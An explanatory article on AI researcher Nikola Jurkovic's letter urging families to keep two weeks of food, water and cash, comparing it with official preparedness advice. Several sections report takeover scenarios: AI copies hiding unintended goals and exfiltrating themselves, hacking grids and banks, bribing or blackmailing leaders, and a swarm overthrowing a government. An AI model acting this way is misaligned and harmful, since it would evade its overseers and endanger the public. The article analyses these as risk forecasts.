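# Nikola Jurkovic's advice to keep two weeks of food and water, and some cash, against an AI crisis in 2027

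## The letter and what it tells families to do

"A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones" is an open letter that Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher who tests advanced AI systems, posted on X on 26 November 2026, Thanksgiving Day in the United States. Most of the letter concerns whether people will keep control of AI, whether most of today's jobs will survive, and what governments should do. Jurkovic also advises keeping about two weeks of food and water at home, and some physical cash.

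People get similar advice in hurricane season, but Jurkovic's reason for it is unusual, a crisis that AI might cause as early as 2027. The advice's value depends on how likely power, payments or food distribution are to fail for a long stretch that year, and on how much two weeks of supplies would help a household if they did.

The account below relies on press reports of the letter. The fullest is Faisal's *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (2026), written for the technology site Paktechstan. *La aterradora carta de un especialista de IA a su familia* (2026), from RT en Español, the Russian state broadcaster's Spanish-language service, is a useful check on it and links to the post on Jurkovic's account, nikolaj2030. *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), an Indian agency story in Deccan Chronicle, confirms the letter's title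 and where it was published.

### Jurkovic and METR

Jurkovic works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer largely by themselves. It aims to find out "whether their developers are on track to lose control of them", meaning that the agents would act against their operators' wishes and the operators could not stop them. For most of its history, METR measured what agents can do, from suggesting small edits to a program to carrying out AI research with no human involved. More recently, it has also looked for ways to tell whether an agent might do things nobody intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain that behavior.

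That work needs the cooperation of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all joined METR in pilot risk assessments and let it use their models free of charge. METR takes no money from them. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. Jurkovic's employer has no product to sell, which lends some credibility to a warning from its staff. But an organisation set up to study a danger will tend to attract people who already think the danger is large.

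Jurkovic's job is close to the subject of the letter. His METR staff page describes him as a member of technical staff who works on running evaluations, threat modelling (working out how a system could cause harm) and AI forecasting, and lists a Harvard degree in Artificial Intelligence and Society. His author page at Forethought, another research organisation, lists a March 2025 study he wrote with Jared Leibowich and Tom Davidson. They interviewed AI researchers about whether advanced AI could speed up progress in AI itself, a possibility on which much of the letter depends. He therefore writes as a specialist on how AI may develop, but none of this is expertise in power grids, banking or food logistics, so he is a well-informed layman on how long the shops might stay empty.

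The reports suggest that Jurkovic wrote on his own behalf. He sent the letter from his personal account to people he loves, and presented the numbers in it as his own. Neither Faisal nor RT en Español includes any comment from METR or mentions asking for one.

METR's published view is milder than Jurkovic's in some ways and close to it in others. METR thinks AI systems will probably be able to do most of what humans can do eventually, and that humanity could then lose control of systems that are more capable than people and have conflicting goals. A footnote mentions that an older version of the page listed finding new cybersecurity flaws among those future abilities. METR removed it because AI systems can now do it. The page also warns that events could move too fast for people to respond once the danger is obvious. That point alone could support storing supplies in advance, but METR uses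 it to argue for early warnings and for ways to check what AI developers are doing. The page gives no date, odds or advice to households, all of which come from Jurkovic.

### From Thanksgiving to the cupboard

Jurkovic opens the letter by writing that this is the first Thanksgiving when he is not sure his family will live to see the next one.

Jurkovic then warns that AI may overtake even the cleverest people as soon as 2027. Unless countries agree on strict limits, he thinks, such systems could go on improving themselves until nobody can control them. He names three ways this could end badly: an AI escapes control and breaks into critical infrastructure, people use AI to make biological weapons, or leaders hand too many decisions to machines. He points to incidents this year in which AI systems reportedly helped hack several companies. He writes that the damage so far has been mostly financial,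 but that next year's could include mass casualties.

A good part of the letter is about work. Even if humanity avoids a catastrophe, Jurkovic expects most present jobs to disappear within ten years, leaving most of the world unemployed. He also warns that plans for education, a career or children could be disrupted within one to five years. This may be the most practical passage for his family, since it bears on decisions they are making now, which two weeks of tinned food would not help with.

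His main demand is for strict international rules that slow the race between AI developers and give the world time to assess the risks. He suggests that readers help by pressing their political representatives. He also wants more people to work on AI safety. Faisal reports that he asks readers to encourage scientists, engineers, economists and philosophers to take up the work, while RT en Español reports that he asks people in such fields directly to devote their careers to it. Both versions are consistent with his comments on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. He has urged colleagues there to contact their "smart friends" outside the field and persuade them to switch. He has also argued there that AI companies should practise slowing down on a small scale now, so that a larger slowdown has precedents to build on.

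Only after all this does the supply advice arrive. In Faisal's report it takes up one sentence in twelve paragraphs. RT gives it one sentence too, late in the last paragraph, but RT also chose that sentence for the line directly under its headline, ahead of the jobs, the rules and the bioweapons. A reader who got no further would have taken the letter for a piece about emergency stores. (The two reports may of course have compressed some parts of the letter more than others, so these proportions are only a rough guide to the original.)

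### Two estimates

The letter contains two probabilities, and they differ in more than size.

In the nearer forecast, as Faisal reports it, Jurkovic sees a 5 to 20 per cent chance that people cannot celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, either because an AI beyond anyone's control has taken over or because something has badly disrupted everyday life. The later forecast runs to the end of 2030. Jurkovic writes that "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development", the probability that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered" by then is "similar to that of a coin toss". Disempowerment is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. People might die in the process, or everyone might survive under arrangements they can no longer change.

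News coverage lost much of this. Deccan Chronicle's headline gives a 50 per cent risk "to humanity" by 2030 but leaves out the condition about a slowdown, the part Jurkovic most wants governments to act on. Faisal's headline keeps the slowdown but applies the 50 per cent to "survival", although humanity could be disempowered and still survive. The summary under it describes the 2027 figure as a chance of "major disruption" and omits the AI takeover. RT translates "disempowered" with a phrase that means ceding control, although an AI could also take control without people handing it over.

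Jurkovic's forecast is conditional, but his forum comments suggest he thinks the world is probably heading for the bad scenario. He calls a sane global agreement on AI development plausible and puts its probability at more than 20 per cent. But he thinks it more likely than not that the companies will race ahead and, within three years, start a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

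The 2027 figure matters more for the supply advice, but it combines two very different outcomes, and neither report gives a split between them. Two weeks of food could help a family through a breakdown of services but would do little against an AI that had taken over for good. If nearly all of the 5 to 20 per cent is disruption, the figure is a strong reason to buy supplies, and if nearly all of it is takeover, it is almost irrelevant to that decision. The forecast is also about the holidays at the end of the year, so it would not count a three-week power failure in March that engineers had repaired by summer, even though stored water would help in one. The chance that the supplies will be useful could therefore be higher or lower than the figure.

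Most of the risk Jurkovic describes falls after 2027, the year for which he suggests preparing. Even if his 2027 estimate referred entirely to takeover and the top of its range were correct, about 30 of the roughly 50 percentage points in his estimate for takeover by 2030 would fall between 2028 and 2030. This comparison is loose because only one of the estimates includes the condition about a slowdown. Households also can't prepare for most of what he fears, which may be why the political requests take up much more of the letter.

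According to Faisal, Jurkovic was careful to present these numbers as personal assessments, and had acknowledged before that he sees higher risks than many of his peers do. Faisal compares them with the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google vice-president, who sees a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. The figures are only loosely comparable, because Hinton's covers a longer period and excludes outcomes in which humanity survives but is powerless. Still, the comparison gives some idea of where Jurkovic stands among people who are worried about AI.

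Jurkovic often puts numbers on such things, and doing so is part of his job. He has posted on LessWrong a list of forecasts for the months up to 1 July 2027, with odds on record-breaking cyberattacks, on a large power failure and on an AI copying itself out of a company's computers without instructions. He marked some of them "hard to estimate" and said he would be happy for people to score him on the results. This counts in his favour, since he has something to lose if he scores badly. It does not make his estimate of 5 to 20 per cent any firmer, and by giving so wide a range he already admits that he does not know.

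### The advice, word by word

Faisal reports that Jurkovic advises families to "keep about two weeks' worth of food and water at home" and to hold "some physical cash in case online banking stops working". The wording is Faisal's, since he puts the coin-toss sentence in quotation marks but not this advice. RT also paraphrases the advice, so the closest available version is a careful summary.

The two reports agree on the substance of the advice. The two-week period applies only to the food and water. Neither report specifies how much cash to keep or how long it should last, so families have to decide that for themselves. The reports also don't give an amount of water per person, a type of food or a date by which to have everything at home.

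Small changes of wording in the press have altered the tone. RT en Español writes of preparing *reservas* (reserves) and leaves out the "about". Other coverage has used "stockpile" and "14 days of rations", which look like the reporters' own words, since nothing like them appears in Faisal's version. "Stockpile" suggests a large hoard, "rations" suggests a siege, and "14 days" makes a rough quantity exact. Faisal describes something closer to a full larder. A household that cooks at home and buys in bulk may already have most of the food, though probably not the water. The adjective *aterradora* (terrifying) in RT's headline is also the newsroom's own.

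The reports give a reason for keeping cash, which is that online banking could fail, but neither spells out a reason for the food and water. RT follows the advice immediately with Jurkovic's warning that next year could bring an event "much more disruptive than COVID", so the warning reads like the explanation. Faisal places the same warning much earlier, next to the 2027 estimate. The comparison with COVID is not much help to someone deciding what to buy. The pandemic closed schools and workplaces for months, but in most rich countries tap water and card payments kept working throughout. A family would need two weeks of its own drinking water in a different kind of emergency, one in which water and payment systems had stopped working.

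## Jurkovic's case: the disruptions the advice prepares for

Jurkovic advises preparing because he thinks AI systems may take over much of the work of building better AI systems during 2027. Within months, the people in charge could then be unable to keep up with the results. He argues that this could lead to power cuts and frozen bank accounts, but a reader can take those risks seriously without accepting all of his forecast about AI.

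### Why 2027

Thirteen days before the letter, Jurkovic (2026) set out his reasoning for specialists in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*. He wrote that AI would probably "dramatically automate and accelerate AI research in 2027". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which he has defined as a system able to do 95 per cent of the remote work that existed in 2022. Superintelligence is the next stage, when AI is well beyond the smartest humans.

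He has in mind a feedback loop in AI research. Researchers at an AI company write code, run experiments and use what they learn to train the next model. If the current model can do a good part of that work, the next one arrives sooner and is better at research, which brings forward the one after it. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a fully closed loop as still to come. It also warns that such a loop might raise the risk of people losing control, because any weakness in how a company secures and monitors its systems would matter much more once those systems were building their successors.

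Jurkovic's main evidence comes from his own employer, METR, which published an assessment in early November 2026 of how much faster research at Anthropic had become. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The update converts this into a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of runaway acceleration in AI research in 2027. Jurkovic had thought the scenario extremely bullish, and now reality seemed to be ahead of it. METR's estimate is rough, though, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

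Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence, if nobody deliberately slows things down, is "perhaps" early 2028. So he considers its arrival "as early as 2027", as the letter puts it, slightly less likely than not. And since he gives only a 5 to 20 per cent chance that the 2027 holidays cannot go ahead, he must also think that if superintelligence arrives that year, there will most likely be no catastrophe before the end of December.

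The weakest step in the argument is from faster AI research to superintelligence. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, objects to the conclusions people have drawn from them. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence to take longer accept this speed-up but doubt that an AI that is superb at AI research would quickly become superb at everything else, since it might need data from other fields that takes time to collect. METR's assessment has no bearing on that doubt. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration.

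This is a good objection to Jurkovic's date for superintelligence, but it weakens the supply advice much less, because the strongest case for stocking up in 2027 doesn't depend on superintelligence. To break into a bank or a water company, an AI would only need to be better at breaking in than the defenders are at keeping it out, even if it didn't surpass humans at everything. Hacking is also close to the kind of software work at which AI is improving fastest.

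### Task length

The best-known measure of that improvement also comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's "time horizon" is the time skilled people need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. For example, a system with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that would take a good engineer two hours, though the system itself may need only minutes.

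METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper with Jurkovic among its many authors. The longest horizon was then about an hour. On 20 November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

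The doubling time has itself been shrinking. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, were using estimates of four to four and a half months. (METR has changed its tasks along the way, so these figures do not all come from the same ruler.)

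Suppose the latest rate holds for a year. Twelve months contain 12 ÷ 3.6, or about 3.3, doublings, which multiply the starting figure by roughly ten:

27 hours × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 270 hours

At 40 hours a week, that is almost seven weeks of skilled work by November 2027. A doubling time of four and a half months gives about 170 hours, a little over four weeks. Even the old historical rate of 210 days gives about 90 hours. In its essay, Anthropic starts from the 12-hour tasks that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could manage and similarly expects that systems in 2027 could handle tasks that take a person weeks if the trend holds. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the doubling time, which supports Jurkovic's case.

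But the calculation doesn't directly measure harm. It concerns jobs at which the system still fails half the time, in settings where a computer can check the answer. An intruder in a real power company has no such check, and it has to work on old and unusual equipment against staff who may notice its first mistake. However, an intruder that fails half the time can try many companies. The defenders will have 270-hour systems too, and nobody knows which side gains more. A longer horizon also doesn't give a system a motive to attack, or give a criminal access to the system. Kokotajlo and his co-authors rely heavily on the trend but say that it has flaws. They rate it as the best single piece of evidence for when AI will automate coding, which is a narrower question.

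### How his forecasts have moved

Jurkovic's earlier *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, from December 2024, gave the end of 2027 as his median date for AGI and described year by year how it might arrive. In this scenario, AI assistants would do most two-hour software tasks by the end of 2025. By the end of 2026, agents would be "competently doing multi-day coding tasks", and the US government would have locked down the AI companies under oversight close to nationalisation. In 2027, AI agents would make up most of each company's effective workforce, and AGI would follow by December.

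The technical half of that has held up rather well, since 27 hours is more than three working days, although "competently" suggests a success rate above 50%. The political half has not held up, because nothing close to nationalisation had happened with a few weeks of 2026 left.

He has also changed the date. In February 2026 he added a note to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* that moved his median to the end of 2029. He wrote that his numerical predictions for 2025 had been "a bit too bullish" and that what AI did achieve had changed the world less than he expected. On 17 November 2026, nine days before he posted the letter, he moved the median back to around the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

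Jurkovic may have been following the evidence, and he did publish both changes. But his forecast moved two years later and then two years earlier within nine months. The second change rests largely on one assessment with a wide range of error, and a family reading the letter at Thanksgiving would not have known that, as recently as the spring, its author had expected AGI two years later than he now did.

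Lifland and five co-authors also moved their forecasts of timing in the same direction that month. Faisal does not say where Jurkovic acknowledged seeing higher risks than many of his peers, so it is hard to know what he meant. He may have meant that he expects things to go worse than they do, rather than sooner.

He seems to act on these views. In comments on LessWrong, Jurkovic has urged people who work on AI safety to spend 2027 and 2028 in Washington or the San Francisco Bay Area, and to think of the move as a long work trip. He made an exception for anyone who thinks they will probably die within the year and would rather spend the time with family. But when a reader of the 2024 post offered to bet against superintelligence arriving so soon, he declined "for now", because it was unclear whether anyone would be alive afterwards or whether money would still have value.

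The advice to store food and water is a recent addition. The 2024 post lists many "robustly good actions", including applying for jobs at AI companies, adjusting one's investments, staying out of debt and looking after one's health, but it doesn't mention supplies. That list was for colleagues who wanted to influence events, while the letter is for relatives who mostly can't. This may explain the addition just as well as a change in his fears would.

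### An AI inside the power grid

Of the three dangers in the letter, an uncontrolled AI that breaches critical infrastructure leads most directly to a household without water.

The crisis would probably begin inside an AI company that runs many copies of its best model as researchers, with access to its code and computers. If those copies pursue something their developers did not intend, and hide it, they may be able to copy the model's files to machines outside the company. In his list of forecasts up to 1 July 2027, Jurkovic gives a 25 per cent chance of public reports that a near-frontier AI has done this without instructions. If it happens, he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the company can convince the AI safety community that it has found and deleted every copy. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a one-in-eight chance that an AI will be presumed loose on the internet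 by the middle of 2027.

From there the system would need computers and money, and it could get both by hacking. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises an interview in which Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, described what might follow. In his scenario, a swarm of AI agents gains effective control of the company that made it and copies itself onto outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government. Christiano stressed that the timing is very uncertain but thought all of this could plausibly happen within six to twelve months.

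A family would first notice a much smaller part of this. Banks approve payments and supermarkets order stock over computer networks, so an intruder in those networks could leave people unable to pay or shelves unfilled. Electricity matters most because other services fail without it, whereas a payment failure alone would not cut off the water. In a power cut, tills and card readers stop working, petrol stations cannot pump fuel, and the water supply fails once the stored water and the fuel for backup generators run out.

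Defenders may cause outages that the attacker did not intend. A bank that finds an intruder may shut down its own app while it investigates, and a grid operator that no longer trusts its control system may disconnect part of it. But an AI that runs in data centres needs electricity and working networks. If it were winning, it would have good reason to keep both running, so the worst version of this scenario might involve no blackout at all. Weeks without services seem more likely in a messy, undecided struggle, or when criminals use AI for ordinary extortion.

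Jurkovic thinks a record-breaking cyberattack is far more likely than a large blackout. He gives a 60 per cent chance that the costliest cyberattack in history will happen by July 2027, exceeding the $10 billion in damage he attributes to NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. He gives a 10 per cent chance of an attack ten times as costly as NotPetya, and a 5 per cent chance of a grid failure that cuts off more than 10 million people for more than a day in a country not at war. The grid forecast covers almost the whole world, does not require AI to be the cause, and would come true after a day and a half, so it is not an estimate of how likely a particular town is to go two weeks without water.

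These figures fit the advice about cash better than the advice about water. Landymore (2026), in *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping*, reported in October that a mass cyberattack on supermarkets had led experts to fear the financial system could be next. Jurkovic suggests keeping cash in case people lose access to an account for a few days, which is a modest and believable event.

### A disease made with AI's help

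In the second scenario, someone who wants to cause mass death but doesn't know how to make a biological weapon gets help from an AI system. This could be a model whose safeguards have failed, or one that anyone can download and run. The scenario doesn't require an AI to escape. AI increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, and the disease then spreads as any other would.

For a household, a pandemic would look more like 2020 than like a blackout. People would avoid shops, or governments would tell them to. Shelves would thin out as customers stocked up and as drivers and warehouse staff fell ill. Water and power would continue as long as enough people turned up to run them. Enough did during COVID, but fewer might if the disease were much deadlier, because technicians at a water works might reasonably decide to stay at home with their children. Services could therefore fail,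 but only because workers were sick or frightened, and probably after weeks of warning. The emergency would last for months.

Jurkovic gives a 1 per cent chance that an AI-enabled bioweapon spreads before July 2027 and eventually kills more people than COVID did, though he claims only that the order of magnitude seems right. A 1 per cent chance of millions of deaths is an excellent reason to want the strict rules he asks for. It is a weaker reason to store water, because the disease would also have to interrupt the water supply, which is less certain.

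### Decisions handed to machines

In the third scenario, political and business leaders let AI systems make more and more of the important decisions, and nothing breaks down. They do this because the systems are quicker or cheaper than the people they replace, or have a better record. Competitors and rival governments then feel obliged to do the same. Eventually nobody in these companies and governments understands the work well enough to check it, and any that took the decisions back would be run worse than its rivals.

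Jurkovic's 2024 story describes how this could happen inside an AI company. In early 2027, the company's leaders mostly decide how to divide millions of AI agents among research areas, and human employees answer questions when groups of agents get stuck. By the end of 2028, people can no longer contribute to the technical research. They still hold the top jobs, but they depend on the agents to tell them what is happening.

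An ordinary family might notice very little. A machine might refuse it a loan, or no human might hear its appeal. The shops would be open, quite possibly better stocked than before, and cards would work. Humanity could lose control of its future this way without a single power cut, and stored food would not help. The exception would be if a machine in charge of something dangerous, such as weapons or a power grid, made a serious mistake.

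Much the same applies to the slower harm that Jurkovic predicts, the loss of most present jobs within ten years. Goods would be on the shelves, but families would lack the wages to buy them for years, far longer than two weeks of supplies would last. The prediction seems less extreme alongside his other views. If AI could do 95 per cent of remote work by the end of 2027, a decade would be a fairly generous allowance for employers to act on it and for machines to take over physical work as well. But he has already misjudged how quickly employers act, and found that AI had changed the world less in 2025 than he had expected.

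### "Much more disruptive than COVID"

The letter also warns that next year could bring something much more disruptive than COVID. That could mean an event that lasts longer or does more damage worldwide but still leaves the taps running, as COVID did. It could also mean a total ten-day failure of services in one country, which would be harder on the people living there but do far less damage worldwide. Two weeks of supplies suit that kind of short failure, but the comparison with COVID probably makes most people picture a long pandemic.

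The warning also goes well beyond most of what he forecast for the first half of the year. An attack ten times as costly as NotPetya would do about $100 billion of damage, whereas the pandemic cost the world economy trillions. A day-long grid failure would also do far less harm than the pandemic. Only the bioweapon, at 1 per cent, and an escaped AI, at about one in eight, could plausibly become worse than COVID, and many escaped AIs might not. His list was never meant to be complete, but it suggests that he places most of the danger either in the second half of 2027, after AI has had more time to speed up its own development, or in kinds of event that he did not list.

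One such event is war. In the 2024 post, Jurkovic put the probability of nuclear war within ten years at around 15 per cent, mostly because he expected extreme tension between countries as AI advanced. A state might attack if it believed its rival was about to gain a permanent military advantage. A 15 per cent risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1.6 per cent a year, but on his reasoning the risk would be concentrated in the years of fastest progress, which he now thinks are close. Neither press account of the letter includes war among its dangers. Yet a nuclear war, or even a conventional one fought partly through attacks on power stations and banks, would be more certain to cause weeks without shops, water or payments than any danger the two accounts do include.

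## Others who recommend household supplies, and their reasons

In the six weeks before Jurkovic's letter, several people publicly advised households to prepare for a failure of digital services, and governments and relief organisations had recommended emergency food and water for years. Few of them gave an AI takeover as the reason. The reasons matter because they affect how much a family should store. A family preparing for a storm needs enough to last until help arrives from unaffected places, but an attack on a whole country's banks and power stations may leave no unaffected places to send help.

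### Preparing for cyberattacks

The closest earlier match to the supply advice is a checklist that Andreas Stuhlmüller, co-founder and chief executive of the AI research company Elicit, posted on X in mid-October 2026, just after a cyberattack on French supermarkets. Landymore reports that Stuhlmüller was preparing for AI-powered cyberattacks that could take out financial systems, power grids and the internet. He recommends enough cash for a few weeks of spending, weeks' worth of food and water, and a hand-crank emergency radio. He also suggests a battery, a generator, solar panels, and a Starlink satellite internet terminal in case the local internet fails.

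This is a good deal more than Jurkovic asks for. Jurkovic suggests "some" cash, whereas a few weeks of spending would come to thousands of dollars for many families. Solar panels and a generator are also a large expense, and they make most sense for someone who expects the power to stay off for a long time. (Landymore calls the recommendations paranoid, in an article that otherwise treats the danger as real.)

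Stuhlmüller's reason is also simpler than Jurkovic's. His checklist would be useful even if nobody lost control of an AI system, because a criminal gang or a hostile state could use one as a tool. Landymore cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that AI-enabled attacks rose by nearly 90 per cent in a year. Most of those attacks never interrupt anyone's water or shopping, and CrowdStrike sells protection against them. Still, unlike an AI takeover, such attacks are already happening.

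Someone who fears an AI takeover may still buy supplies only because of cyberattacks. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is little point in preparing for an AI that kills everyone, since even the most luxurious bunker would be useless, or for a future in which life goes on much as normal. It focuses instead on cases where things go badly wrong but a household can still help itself, such as AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks. It suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on becoming more resilient, then going back to helping prevent the disasters.

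This may be the best explanation of why a letter about human extinction mentions two weeks of food, although neither press account reports Jurkovic making the argument. It doesn't show that the cases in between are likely. The preparations are also slightly more useful than the argument implies, since a family can eat the tins if nothing happens.

Similar advice reached a much larger audience in the United States after a run of technical failures in November. The Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours on Friday the 13th, and JPMorgan Chase had trouble with bank transactions the following Monday. On Tuesday, Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer who now runs a security company, recommended a "digital disaster plan" on television. In ABC News' *Cybersecurity expert shares why people should have a 'digital disaster plan'*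 (2026), she suggests spreading money across several banks and being able to pay by cheque or cash if Google Pay or Apple Pay is "down for the day".

Payton's main point was that technology often fails without criminals causing it. Many companies depend on the same little-known suppliers, so a fault at one supplier can spread to hundreds or thousands of companies. She mentioned AI only as a tool criminals use to search for weaknesses. ABC's account of her plan doesn't include food or water, which is reasonable for an outage that lasts a day.

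Four days later, on 21 November, the *New York Times* published an article by Ron Lieber on planning for a much longer failure. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *AI 'prepping' for the medium term*, describes it as Lieber's plan for keeping a Brooklyn household going through a "shutdown week", with the country's infrastructure down. John Palfrey of the MacArthur Foundation, who has known Lieber since law school, describes the subject as AI-related disasters "or other digital calamity". In *Have you turned into an AI Prepper?* (2026), Palfrey also guesses that the makers of Jackery battery packs and the Rand McNally road atlas sold a lot of stock after the article appeared, so Lieber presumably recommended such products. A paper atlas would be useful if the phone network were down, whatever the cause.

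Lieber's plan covers about half the time Jurkovic suggests, for a similar breakdown. It appeared five days before the letter, and some of Jurkovic's relatives may well have read it already.

Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, is more interested in what to do if the power stays on. He would start with email, because anyone who takes over a person's main email account can reset the passwords for many other services. Losing access through a provider's mistake can be nearly as bad. He cites a man whom Google locked out of his account after a false fraud alert, and recommends choosing an email provider with some care. This takes an afternoon, and losing an email account is much more common than a week without shops.

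Stuhlmüller wrote just after the French attack and Payton during the American outages, and Lieber's article followed within days. They may all have been reacting to the same few weeks of news, so their recommendations can't all be treated as independent. Their agreement shows that concern about digital failures had spread well beyond AI safety researchers, but it adds little to the evidence that a long failure is coming.

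### A survivalist's warning

Some people had also recommended storing food in case of an AI takeover. Earlier in 2026, SurvivalBlog's founder, James Wesley Rawles, published *A Brief But Very Serious Word of Warning on AI* on the site. He writes that he tries not to be an alarmist, and describes how an AI could take over the world in twelve days.

In this worst case, a self-aware AI escapes from its developers on the first day and spreads to servers around the world on the second. By the end of the first week, it has bribed or blackmailed selected leaders, taken over the media and begun looting banks. It then attacks infrastructure, mainly through the industrial control systems that run equipment such as pumps and power stations. A declaration of world peace and a global digital currency follows on the twelfth day. Rawles adds that the timing could be wrong by a factor of ten and that the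 whole process might take years or only minutes.

Rawles's scenario begins like Jurkovic's, in which an AI escapes and breaks into critical infrastructure, but his advice is very different. He considers an internet-connected apartment in a big city the worst place to be, and an off-grid farm with gravity-fed spring water the best. He told readers that spring and summer 2026 might be their last chance to move to the countryside, and that 2026 might be their last chance to buy long-term storage food and medical gear.

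The difference comes from how long each man's preparations would have to last. In Rawles's story, the AI attacks the infrastructure only of countries that refuse to cooperate, and the other countries do very well. He also fears that people who resist will have their bank balances wiped, and he links AI to the biblical prophecy of a time when nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast. Someone permanently shut out of the economy needs land and a spring, because two weeks of tinned food would only delay the problem. Rawles's advice is therefore consistent with what he expects.

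The forecast itself is weaker. Spring and summer have passed without a takeover, and Rawles presents the twelve days as an extrapolation and gives no probability. He also has products to sell to people who believe him, including a print newsletter and a book on choosing a rural retreat.

### Official advice on days, water and cash

Governments cite more familiar emergencies. The British government launched its "Be Ready" campaign on 22 October 2026, five weeks before the letter. According to the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), the campaign is the first stage of a three-year effort to help people prepare for events such as severe weather, which can interrupt power, water, phones and the internet. Ministers pointed to the previous winter's storms and the summer's wildfires. The next day the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britons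 needed to be better prepared for emergencies, as Gulf Times' *Don't panic* (2026) reports.

The campaign's *Be Ready Checklist* (2026) recommends three days of food that needs no refrigeration or cooking, and three litres of drinking water per person per day. Cooking and washing would need more water. The checklist includes cash in a mix of coins and notes but gives no amount. Households can build up supplies gradually during normal shopping and check expiry dates every six months. The checklist also advises buying ready-made baby formula, since parents may be unable to boil water for the powdered kind.

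The three-day figure is based on the assumption that if households that can manage alone do so, emergency services can go first to people who can't. It is therefore not a forecast that emergencies will end after three days. The government has published advice for households since May 2024, and the Cabinet Office acknowledges that much of it has not changed, so the campaign is not a sudden response to AI.

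France, Ireland and the Netherlands also recommend three days of supplies, and the European Commission's preparedness strategy of March 2025 recommends a minimum of 72 hours. Other European governments recommend more. Sweden's brochure of November 2024, *In case of crisis or war*, recommends supplies for at least a week, with about three litres of water per person per day. It also advises people to keep at least a week's worth of cash in different denominations, which is more specific than anything in the accounts of Jurkovic's letter.

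Germany's federal civil protection office, the BBK, goes further and wants households to be able to get by for ten days without shopping, according to the City of Bonn's *Emergency prevention*. An English-language *Checklist* on the website of the German town of Idar-Oberstein recommends two litres of drinking water per person per day. It has boxes to tick for three, five, seven and ten days, so a household can start with a smaller supply. The German authorities are concerned about long power cuts and, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, also about war.

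The American standards are the most relevant to Jurkovic's family. Ready.gov, the federal government's preparedness site, has long recommended "several days" of food and a gallon (3.8 litres) of water per person per day, for drinking and sanitation. The American Red Cross recommends the same amount of water per day, and for years has advised keeping a three-day supply for an evacuation and a two-week supply for the home. The letter also recommends two weeks, although the Red Cross is mainly concerned with hurricanes, floods and earthquakes.

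The Osher Lifelong Learning Institute's *Practical Preparedness Checklist*, a handout for a class at California State University, Fullerton, recommends three to seven days of supplies and describes them as a "buffer, not hoarding". It also suggests keeping cash in one-, five- and ten-dollar bills. Small bills are useful because a shop without a working till may have trouble giving change for a hundred.

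| Source | Days of supplies | Water per person per day | Cash | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic's letter | About 14 | No amount | Some | An AI crisis; online banking could fail |
| Stuhlmüller, in Landymore | "Weeks" | No daily amount | A few weeks of spending | AI-powered cyberattacks |
| American Red Cross | 14 at home, 3 for evacuation | 3.8 litres | No amount | Natural disasters and other emergencies |
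| Ready.gov (US) | "Several" | 3.8 litres | No amount | Disasters of all kinds |
| Germany (City of Bonn; *Checklist*) | 10 | 2 litres | No amount | Power cuts, disasters, war |
| Sweden (2024) | At least 7 | 3 litres | At least a week's worth | War and other crises |
| UK (*Be Ready Checklist*) | 3 | 3 litres, for drinking only | Coins and notes, no amount | Severe weather, cyberattacks |
| European Commission (2025) | At least 3 | No amount | No amount | Disasters and attacks of all kinds |

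Two weeks is therefore at the top of the official range. An American who follows Red Cross advice already has what Jurkovic recommends, apart from any extra cash. A German would need four more days of supplies than the government recommends. A British family would need almost five times what its government suggests, and could fairly call Jurkovic's advice demanding.

The recommendations differ more in water than in days, because the daily amounts also differ. The British recommendation comes to 9 litres per person, the German to 20, the Swedish to 21 and the American Red Cross's two-week supply to about 53. Jurkovic's two weeks could mean 28 litres at the German rate or about 53 at the American one, and the press accounts of the letter do not indicate which he meant.

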